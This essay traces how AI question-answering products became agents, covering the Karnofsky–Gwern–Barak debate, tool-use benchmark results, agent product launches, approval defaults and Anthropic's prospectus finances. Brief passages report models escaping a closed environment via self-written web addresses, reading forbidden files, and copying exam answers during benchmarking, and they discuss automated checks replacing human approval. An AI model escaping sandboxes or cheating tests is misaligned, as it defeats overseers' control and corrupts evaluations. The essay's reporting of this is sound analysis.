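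Gwern responds that no hard boundary separates a program from its surroundings, and he uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue the point. Google constantly tests versions of the app on its users to increase usage. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and the app then measures the new traffic. On this view the app is a "secret agent" whose goal is site visits and advertising revenue. The feedback is real, so a tool with millions of users can affect roads it doesn't control. But if the definition of an agent is broad enough to include Google Maps, the claim that agents will beat tools no longer implies that Google has to build anything beyond Google Maps.

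### The intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, starts from the opposite intuition in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A forklift has no plans of its own, but it gives its driver strength. Barak thinks large text predictors such as OpenAI's GPT models can supply intelligence in the same way, to a person or to an agent. He suggests imagining a future model that receives all of the past year's physics papers and has to predict the next one. To do this well, the model would have to be very good at physics, even though it would only be continuing a text.

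Barak's main argument concerns computing power. He assumes that a model's intelligence rises with the computation and data used to train it, and argues that prediction can use far more of both than action can. Text already exists, and the next word serves as the correct answer without any labeling, while a system that learns by acting has to wait to see what happens. Barak uses a figure of 3.6 trillion training steps, which would take about 114,000 years at one action per second, though parallel copies and simulations would shorten the wait. He therefore describes a share-trading agent built on GPT-4 as a thin layer of adaptation on top of a "forklift", the underlying model, which accounts for 99.9% of the computing.

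This also limits what the glue example can show. Gwern's case is strongest when data is expensive, as when every answer uses up a sample, because choosing the questions then saves a lot of money. Choosing them matters less when trillions of answers are already available for free, which is where Barak's case is strongest.

Readers soon asked Barak about Gwern's essay, and he replied that he wasn't defending the position it attacks. He does not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, and he accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. He also doesn't think that humans must always stay in the loop. He sees tools and agents as specialising more than competing, with agents relying heavily on large static predictors inside them. One reader took the summary of his view to be that a tool doesn't necessarily become an agent. Another replied that the world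 could certainly be in that state, "temporarily". A third raised much the same objection as Tallinn had in 2011, that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent.

Barak's concessions narrow the disagreement to where good answers come from. His 99.9% figure doesn't settle this because it measures only a share of the computing. A small addition might still make a large difference to the answers, just as a forklift is of little use without a steering wheel.

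### The same model with and without tools

Developers can test this by giving a model the same questions twice, once with only its own reasoning and once with programs it can call. The model's training is the same both times, so any difference in its answers comes from what it can do while answering.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, is the most common test for comparing a model's answers with and without tools. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick internet search. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 60.9% right without tools and 65.0% with them, a difference of about 100 questions. Anthropic kept the questions, the grading model and the limit of one million tokens (words or parts of words) the same. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages, and write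 and run code. Anthropic turned on all the tools together, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from searching and how much from calculation.

Weaker models gain more from tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a tracker of published scores, lists V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, by DeepSeek's own figures. DeepSeek did not say which tools it used, so the comparison with Anthropic's models is only rough.

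| Model | Without tools | With tools | Net share of missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 30% |

DeepSeek's model with tools almost matches Fable 5.1 without them, which gives both writers some support. The predictor alone produces most of the correct answers in every row, as Barak would expect, but a company that refuses to add tools can lose its lead to a rival with a much weaker model. Fable 5 with tools also beats its successor without them, so a seller who gives up tools loses more on this test than that upgrade gained.

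The advantage from tools may be shrinking as models learn more. A page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, nearly twice the gain of Fable 5.1. But that model could use up to three million tokens with tools, and longer work may account for some of its larger gain. The exam is also ageing, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now lists the full version as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a variant called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

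A model that can search the web may also find the exam's answers there. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam, has another model read the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the model copied it from such a source. The known effect is small. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected an earlier model's score from 53.1% to 53.0% after better checks found three more cases of cheating (Anthropic, 2026).

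The biggest gains in the Fable 5.1 results come from tests where the model needs no internet at all:

| Test | What the model has to do | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read values from specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write a program that reproduces a pictured machine part | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| ArXivMath | Solve problems from new mathematics papers | 91.3% | 93.9% |
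| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

For Chartography, Anthropic gave the model the image, a tool for cropping it and a closed environment for running code. The model could then enlarge part of a chart and measure it instead of judging the whole picture at once. This more than doubled its score and nearly erased the differences between models. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by about 3 with them. Anthropic also found that letting a model work on the image with code can be much cheaper than having it think for longer.

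BenchCAD scores a model's part by how much its volume overlaps with that of the correct part, where 1 is a perfect match. With tools, the model can run its program, look at the resulting shape and correct it. This is close to what Gwern had in mind, because the gain depends on seeing the result of one attempt before making the next.

The other two rows are less favourable to him. ArXivMath had only 49 problems, so the gain is little more than one problem. (Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards.) On GDP.pdf, tools made no real difference to Fable 5.1, although they raised the older Fable 5 from 82.7% to 87.1%. A model that can already read the whole document may have little left to discover by acting. The superset proof allows for a tie like this, but it doesn't predict which products will gain nothing from acting and which will double their scores.

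Forecasting often requires news more recent than the model's training data. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026. If a customer asks in December whether a strike that began in November will be over by Christmas, the model can't know from its training that the strike began, however well it reasons. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably understate the value of search to a company that sells forecasts, because most of the exam's answers don't change from one month to the next. Still, the model doesn't have to do the searching itself. A programmer can write a fixed routine that collects the latest articles on a subject and adds them to every question. The routine can't follow up an unexpected lead, but the forecast would at least take account of the strike.

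### Is searching already agency?

A model that searches, reads the results and then decides what to search for next meets the definition of an agent, but the product is still prediction-only because the customer receives only an answer. Karnofsky's description of a tool also fits this system only in part. His tool calculates from an "existing data set D", whereas this system adds to D by searching as it works. But like his tool, it doesn't execute the action it recommends.

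The autonomy is limited because a search doesn't have to change anything outside the conversation. But whether a search tool is read-only depends partly on how engineers build it. Opening a web page sends a request to another computer, and the address can contain instructions as well as a location. During internal tests, Anthropic found that a model free to write its own addresses could use outside web services to run code beyond its closed environment. For the exam, the company therefore let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results or as links on earlier pages. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a closed environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, though Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

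A company that sells answers therefore faces real pressure to let its models take some actions, but not to make them anything close to free agents. To match the best products at reading charts or designing parts, a model now has to run code in a closed environment. To answer questions about recent events, it needs search, or at least a routine that supplies it with news. None of the gains in these tests required a model to send a message, spend money or change a customer's records. Questions whose answers nobody has yet recorded, like the temperature at which the glue fails, are exceptions because they require new tests, but a technician can run those if there are only a few.

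However, companies that add search and code execution to keep their answers competitive end up with most of an agent, because their scaffold already runs the model in a loop. Only the list of programs the model may call keeps the product prediction-only, and adding a payment service to that list is much less work than building the loop.

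## How did question-answering products become agents?

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky proposed tools as the default picture of advanced AI, a few people who had followed the argument reassessed it. His forecast still looked fair. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, could explain a contract, write a sonnet or find the fault in a program, but it then did nothing more until the user's next prompt. It was far more general than Google Maps but hardly more of an agent. One retrospective credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but took the view that Gwern was winning the argument in the end, because agents were so valuable that people were turning the new models into them as fast as they could.

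Another retrospective revisited a Machine Intelligence Research Institute parable in which an enchanted broom is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. GPT-4 seemed to understand requests like that much as a person would. The author guessed that a few small technical steps would produce a robot that filled the cauldron and stopped. The steps were even smaller for software that works only on a computer.

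### A loop that anyone could add

In 2011, Tallinn asked whether a main loop would turn Karnofsky's tool into a system that acts. Karnofsky partly agreed, but wrote that a program that only sends packets of data wouldn't necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. However, much office work already consists of sending orders, emails, payments and computer code as packets of data.

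Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, programmers outside OpenAI were running it in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published Auto-GPT on March 30. The user typed in a role and up to five goals. The program sent these to GPT-4 with a list of available commands, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code, and asked for the next command in a fixed format. Like any scaffold, it then ran the command and sent the result back to the model. By default, the user had to type "y" before each command ran. The user could also approve several steps in advance or switch on a continuous mode that required no approval, though the instructions advised against using that mode.

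Richards rented GPT-4, as any customer could, through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model and receive its reply. OpenAI supplied the text and charged by the token, while everything that made Auto-GPT an agent ran on the user's own machine. Even if a developer limits its own app to answering questions, customers who rent the model can therefore still build agents with it.

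OpenAI was already making it easier to turn its models into agents. A week before Auto-GPT appeared, it had announced plugins, which let ChatGPT consult outside services such as travel sites and grocery shops. In June 2023 it added function calling to the API. A developer describes a function, for example `send_email(to, body)`, and the model returns a formatted request to use it, which the developer's program then runs. Programmers no longer had to extract commands from ordinary prose. OpenAI advised them to have a person confirm actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but left them to build that step.

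Cheap conversion did not make a good worker. Auto-GPT often repeated the same search or lost track of what it had already done. Long tasks are hard for an unreliable model because the errors multiply. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, then:

```
chance of finishing = p^n
```

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
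| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The formula underestimates how often real agents succeed, because they can notice some mistakes and try again. But it still explains why the same model could be an excellent chatbot, where a person looks at every step, and a hopeless agent, and why a modest improvement in the model could suddenly make it reliable enough at a long task to sell.

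### From programming to errands

Programming was the first trade where companies sold agents on any scale. In March 2024, the startup Cognition presented Devin as a software engineer that could take on a whole job, and said it would free human engineers to work on more interesting problems. Programming suits agents because they can run their code to see whether it works, and a team can inspect it before adding it to the product.

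In October 2024, Anthropic gave developers a test version of computer use, which lets a model operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an instruction, such as a click at certain coordinates. The scaffold performs the click and takes another screenshot. Because the model uses the same screen as people do, websites don't have to build a special connection for it. The model initially performed poorly, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score above 70%.

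Over the next fifteen months, the companies put both abilities into products:

| Product and launch | What the user hands over | What a person must approve or do | Price at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin (Cognition), March 2024 | A programming job | Review the finished code | $500 a month, from December 2024 |
| Operator (OpenAI), January 2025 | Errands on websites, such as forms and grocery orders | Log in, enter payment details, confirm orders | $200 a month |
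| Claude Code (Anthropic), February 2025 | Programming work in the user's own files | Each file edit and command, by default | By the token |
| Codex (OpenAI), May 2025 | Several programming jobs at once, run on OpenAI's servers | Review the finished code | Within the $200 plan and business plans |
| Comet (Perplexity), July 2025 | Tasks in the user's web browser | Little or nothing once a task has started | $200 a month |
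| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | Online research that ends in an action or a document | Confirm high-impact actions, such as a purchase | Within the $20 plan |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic), January 2026 | Office work on files and documents | Confirm significant actions | From $100 a month |

OpenAI's deep research, launched in February 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, doesn't fit the table. It searches the web for up to half an hour and delivers a report with references, so the customer has nothing to approve and the product is still prediction-only. OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. It was free, and paying subscribers could also have an agent work in it.

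Most of the reasons the companies give concern the work that an answer leaves to the reader. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) is planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients, whereas a chatbot would have stopped at the shopping list. Anthropic presented Cowork at its launch as a move from conversation towards delegating work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Anthropic's own sales text, *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* (2026), makes almost exactly the same point as Gwern's first premise. It says that in the chat window of 2024, Claude replied to a question and left the user to make something useful out of the reply.

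The agents of autumn 2026 also remove an earlier human decision, because they don't wait for an instruction. In October, Anthropic offered Claude Duet to a waiting list of American subscribers (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Duet watches the user's connected apps all day, sends a short summary each morning and a message when something needs attention, and takes on jobs from scheduling meetings to building a web app. Anthropic says it built Duet for professionals and small business owners who have more to do than they can keep track of. Duet costs nothing extra on the Pro and Max plans, where it draws on the same usage limits as everything else.

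OpenAI had announced its own version, Dots, three weeks earlier. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, described them as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that remember what they have learned and keep working over time. OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's trial of one. Newton's Dot turned down a radio request that clashed with an appointment and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped with an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents.

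*OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only paying ChatGPT users could have a Dot at launch, and that OpenAI announced a new $500 monthly plan at the same event. Chief executive Sam Altman told reporters there to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Meta's agent Muse, which Mark Zuckerberg promoted heavily that September, is free. Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, which gives Meta a direct interest in having Muse complete a purchase.

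### The chat window takes on the work

Until September 2026, Anthropic sold a question-answering product and an agent under separate names, Chat and Cowork. Its guide, *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, recommended Chat for one-off questions and for thinking a problem through, where the output is "text you'll read or take elsewhere". It recommended Cowork to anyone who would rather hand off the whole job and review the result. Customers who wanted a prediction-only product could therefore choose Chat and avoid the agent.

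On September 16 Anthropic began merging its chat product with Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* told customers to hand over the task and promised, "You keep the final say." The company's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, states that it "began merging Claude Cowork and Claude.ai" that month and that users can now go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

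Anthropic's official reason for merging its chat and agentic products was convenience, since users don't have to decide in advance which product a job needs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, adds several commercial reasons. A single app gives the company a more direct relationship with its users, keeps them in the product for longer and makes it easier to bundle costly features into a subscription. It also appeals to businesses that want to control their employees' use of AI from one place.

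Nolan also points to a possible cost. In a Stanford study of programming, agentic tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat. If the merged product uses the agent to answer easy questions, those answers will cost more to produce, and customers may reach their usage limits sooner.

The merger was still incomplete in November. Claude Code remained a separate product, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* listed Cowork for paid plans only. Anyone can still ask questions and ignore the offer to do more, but subscribers on the new version no longer have a separate place only for asking questions.

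OpenAI made the same change in stages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company moved the main functions of Operator, until then a separate product, into ChatGPT in July 2025. Users still had to choose agent mode from a menu or type "/agent". OpenAI has since withdrawn that mode, and the same source now directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks. Nolan reports that the company also plans to combine ChatGPT, Codex and possibly Atlas in one "superapp".

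Google tested web agents in a research prototype called Project Mariner from December 2024, and in November 2025 it added an agent to its Gemini chat app for subscribers to its most expensive plan. All three companies now have a chat app that can also act, but only Anthropic and OpenAI built theirs by merging in a product they had sold separately.

The same companies still launch features that only inform. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Personal Finance, which lets American subscribers link their bank, loan and investment accounts and ask questions about their money. The entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* mentions balances, spending and questions, but not payments. In a similar feature for health data, from January, Claude reads the figures and explains them. Both features cover areas where a wrong action could do serious harm.

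A read-only feature may later gain the ability to take actions. Anthropic's connection between Claude and Microsoft 365, the office software, could at first only search and read. In July 2026 the company added tools that let Claude send email, change calendars and create files, once an administrator had agreed. It left Microsoft's chat program Teams read-only.

### From a yes for every step to a yes by default

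The approval rules changed along with the products. In November 2025, Anthropic gave its browser extension an option to approve a plan once, after which Claude carried out the entire workflow without asking again. In February 2026, Claude Code still asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Cowork gained scheduled tasks that month, so a job could start without anyone at the keyboard. From July, it could run on Anthropic's servers and continue after the user had closed the laptop. In *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, Anthropic said it made this change because large jobs don't fit into one sitting and work had previously stopped whenever the user stepped away.

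Cowork now has three settings. In Manual, Claude asks for permission and a person chooses "Allow" or "Deny". In Auto, most actions go through an automated check and proceed unless it flags them as risky. In Skip, almost everything goes ahead unchecked. When the merger began in September, Claude's default was to ask before acting, as Nolan reported. By November, Anthropic was making Auto the default on every paid plan except Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. It had already done the same in Claude Code.

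In terms of the break-even rule, the automated check replaces a slow and costly human reviewer with software that costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by boredom, but only Anthropic can measure what share of risky actions it catches. The company warns that the check can miss some, and advises people to watch closely or return to Manual when money, important files or messages in their own name are involved. Claude must still get explicit permission before permanently deleting a file.

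Duet uses the same check. Anthropic promises in its announcement that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", but later says that the classifier approves actions. Both statements can be true only if some actions go ahead with the classifier's approval alone.

From the start, OpenAI based human oversight of ChatGPT agent on the consequences of its actions. The agent asks users to confirm high-impact actions, and on certain sites they must watch it work. OpenAI also trained the model to ask for confirmation before any destructive or irreversible step, according to *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. This requires less of users' attention than asking about every click, but the model or its makers must correctly judge which clicks matter.

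Settings show only what a product allows. The best evidence of what people actually do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on the API. It measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so ordinary use hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

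Approval habits changed more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. This suggests that trust grows with experience, though part of the gap may reflect who keeps using the product. The data covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and people who use it that often may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

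Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they were still supervising but had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for a programmer at a desk but applies less well to a scheduled task that runs at night.

Agents on the API showed a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. Nobody can sensibly approve each of several hundred steps, so human approval thins out just where the work becomes hard to judge. Most of these actions were harmless, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. (Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer reviewed the work later.)

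Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. People therefore still make some decisions in a product that no longer requires them to, but in these cases the model decides when to ask.

### Thirty agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. To qualify, a system had to pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and it had to be able to change something in its surroundings. Of the 30 agents, 24 were released or received a major agentic update in 2024 or 2025. The index includes only agents, so it can't show what share of AI products have become agents.

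It also shows that many companies followed Auto-GPT's method. Apart from the leading American developers and the Chinese ones, nearly all the companies built the scaffold themselves and paid to use another firm's model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual level | Typical approval rule |
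|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | The agent acts, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Approval, if any, only for risky steps such as payments |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while someone designs them, 3 to 5 once in use | The business sets the rules in advance |

In the last group, an employee designs the agent once, and then an event such as a new email or a changed record starts it, whereas a chat app waits for a person's message. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, requires approval by default when customers configure its Breeze agents, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Four of the 30 had no documented way for a user to stop them. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the products, so undocumented controls may exist.

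Comet and ChatGPT agent came out in the same month and did similar things on the web, but their companies chose to require different amounts of user approval. ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive operations such as checkout, while Comet proceeded once it had its instructions.

Staufer and colleagues also saw a problem with chat apps that later mergers would make worse. The same text box can lead to anything from a passive answer to independent action on the web, so users may not foresee which requests will have consequences.

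### Did the market want agents, or did they just become possible?

The launches fit Gwern's argument, but they would also fit if companies had always meant to sell agents and had to wait until the models were good enough. The OSWorld scores support this second explanation. They rose from 14.9% in October 2024 to the 61.4% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven months later, on a revised version of the test. Few customers would buy a product that fails six times out of seven. A surge of launches in 2025 would be expected once the models became good enough, so it is little evidence of how strongly anyone wanted the products beforehand.

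*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares, attributes the change partly to commercial demand. It says that users want agents and investors are excited about them, and it quotes Sam Altman's forecast of January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such remarks show that the companies expected to sell agents, but they are weaker evidence of demand, because chief executives also talk up products that later fail. The supplement also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intend. That might explain why a model takes unrequested initiative, but not why it can use a checkout button, which somebody has to connect.

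Pricing gives clearer, though mixed, evidence of motive. Meta takes a cut of each completed purchase, which suits an agent. But a company can also collect a commission on good advice. Altman's earlier idea of a 2% fee concerned sales that came through deep research, which only writes reports.

Better evidence comes from cases where autonomy differed even though the technology was the same. The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic interprets this to mean that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The evaluator METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures task difficulty and isn't directly comparable with minutes of running time, but it also suggests that most users weren't limited by the model's ability.

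Cowork is a clearer example because its two defaults differed only by customer. In November 2026, the same software, with the same automated check, started in Auto for an ordinary subscriber and in Manual for a large organisation. A large organisation has more to lose from a bad action, or more people whose job is to worry about one, so its L in the break-even rule is higher. This supports Gwern's view that buyers decide how much autonomy a product has, but also shows that some buyers still get a product that asks first.

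The Claude Code figures from early 2026 are the best evidence of what users wanted, because manual approval was then the default and everyone who ran the program without it had changed a setting. Now that Auto is becoming the default, the same statistic will also include people who left the setting alone.

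## How much more do agents earn than tools?

Users can change a setting for free, so the Claude Code figures show what they prefer but not what they would pay for it. Company accounts are better evidence of what they would pay. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, and in an amendment from the following week.

### Anthropic's accounts

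Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) could not recall another prospectus showing such growth at this scale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier.

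Those sums cover everything Anthropic sells. Its revenue table separates customers by how they pay, not by what they buy. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* ("I read the prospectus and finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, customers who pay by usage brought in $13.06 billion in the first half of 2026, and subscribers brought in $3.22 billion. The subscribers' share was about 20%, up slightly from 17% in 2025.

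Neither figure separates agент revenue from chat revenue. A firm that pays by the token may be running an agent, or it may be sorting a million customer reviews into good and bad. A subscriber may only ask questions, or may have Claude Code working all day. Anthropic also attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its policies or terms. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times to train another one on its answers.

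The clearest figure for Claude Code alone is from February 2026, when its run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The analyst called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was $4.73 billion, or $18.9 billion annualized, so Claude Code made up a little over an eighth. That excludes agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models and sell under their own names. The share of revenue from all agents must be higher, but these figures don't show by how much.

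### The twentyfold gap

According to 华尔街见闻's account of the prospectus, users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much. That works out to somewhat under $1,500 a month for the top 5%.

This comparison sets an average against the biggest spenders in the other group, so it doesn't tell us what a typical programmer spends. Suppose the top 5% spend $1,500 and the other 95% spend $75, the same as their colleagues who don't use Claude Code. The average for everyone with Claude Code is then:

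```
0.05 × $1,500 + 0.95 × $75 = $146
```

That is only about twice the figure for the other group. If the remaining 95% spend $300 each, the average rises to $360, nearly five times as much. The published numbers fit either average.

The two groups also differ more in their work than in the kind of product they use. Enterprise users without Claude Code could still use Cowork, which is an agent too, so some of their $75 may have paid for autonomous work. These office workers had an agent available for months and still spent little on average, which suggests that agents may not raise spending in every trade.

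The growth of existing accounts is better evidence of demand. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that organisations already buying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. The measure excludes individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Lorica points out that many of these customers started from a small base. A firm's bill also rises when more of its employees use Claude, even if none of them let it act alone. Spending could still grow a lot. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried notes that these payments made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter.

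### More tokens and more computers

An agent's bill is high partly because the scaffold sends the model the whole growing prompt again on every pass. If the first prompt has p tokens and each pass adds m more, then after n passes the model has read:

```
tokens read = n × p + m × n × (n - 1) / 2
```

If an agent's first prompt is 2,000 tokens and each pass adds 1,000, the model reads 1,325,000 tokens over 50 passes, more than 600 times what it would read to answer one 2,000-token question. Developers charge less for text the model has recently processed, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count. Still, the example shows how agents can reach the thousandfold difference in the Stanford study that Nolan cites.

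Chat sales, unlike agent sales, are also limited by how much users can read. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000 words. An agent can process ten times that number of tokens on a single job during its user's lunch break. A company that sells by the token therefore has a strong reason to prefer agents, even if customers value each token no more than before.

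But if two customers pay the same price per token, the one who spends 20 times as much also uses 20 times as much computing power, so the seller earns more per customer but no more per chip. That matters for Anthropic, which says demand has exceeded its available computing power.

The accounts show how revenue and computing costs changed as agents spread. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.86 billion. The earlier figures in this table are calculated from totals for longer periods given by Sacra, Lorica and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

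| | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.1bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $0.67 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Revenue left after computing | −$0.7bn | $6.0bn | $7.1bn |

Revenue per dollar of computing more than doubled over the year, so the spread of agents clearly didn't ruin the company's margins. But agents may not have caused the improvement, because the computing figure includes the cost of training new models. That cost is the same however many people use the models, so extra sales of any product would have raised the ratio.

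The last quarter looks less favourable. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme. If the short-term contracts are temporary, part of the pressure on profit is too. But they show that it can be expensive to serve customers whose usage grows faster than the seller planned.

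Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, including those it signed after the quarter ended, total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But many of its customers pay by usage and make no multi-year commitments, Fried points out. Anthropic therefore needs customers who will keep its computers busy, and those running agents do this far more than those asking questions.

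### Spending without value

High spending doesn't prove that customers got their money's worth. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The example is extreme and secondhand, but it illustrates a hazard of usage billing. An agent that makes no progress costs as much per token as one that finishes the job, and there may be nobody watching it. In the same article, Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

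Waste makes revenue overstate how much useful work agents do, and price cuts can have the opposite effect. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 lowered customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo. A customer who switches and runs the same tasks therefore gets the same benefit for about 40% less, and would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for the bill to stay level.

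Current revenue also leaves out the cost of accidents that haven't happened yet. Franzen reports that Anthropic considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization that uses it, and whether contractual limits on liability would hold up. The company also warns that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with autonomous systems, and that losses from a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A chatbot can cause harm too, but its seller can at least argue that a person chose to follow the advice. Agents bring in revenue every month, while a very large L in the break-even rule may not appear in the accounts for years.

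### Programmers as customers

Programming may be a poor guide to what agents can earn in other fields. Programmers can check code by running it, which isn't possible with a contract or a marketing plan. They have also adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm. Lorica applies to them an old saying among venture investors that a company's first customers often don't represent the wider market.

Lorica's other reason for caution is that lower costs don't increase demand for every kind of work. Companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper, but cheaper processing of insurance claims doesn't lead to more accidents. Suppose an agent cuts the cost of a job from $100 to $50. A software firm that orders three times as many jobs now spends $150 for every $100 it spent before, while an insurer with 10,000 claims has no more to process, so its spending falls by half.

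The insurer gains a lot in this example, so agents can be well worth buying even when their sellers' revenue from them doesn't grow. In the prospectus, Anthropic cites more than $40 trillion of value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica objects that this isn't the revenue available to companies that sell models.

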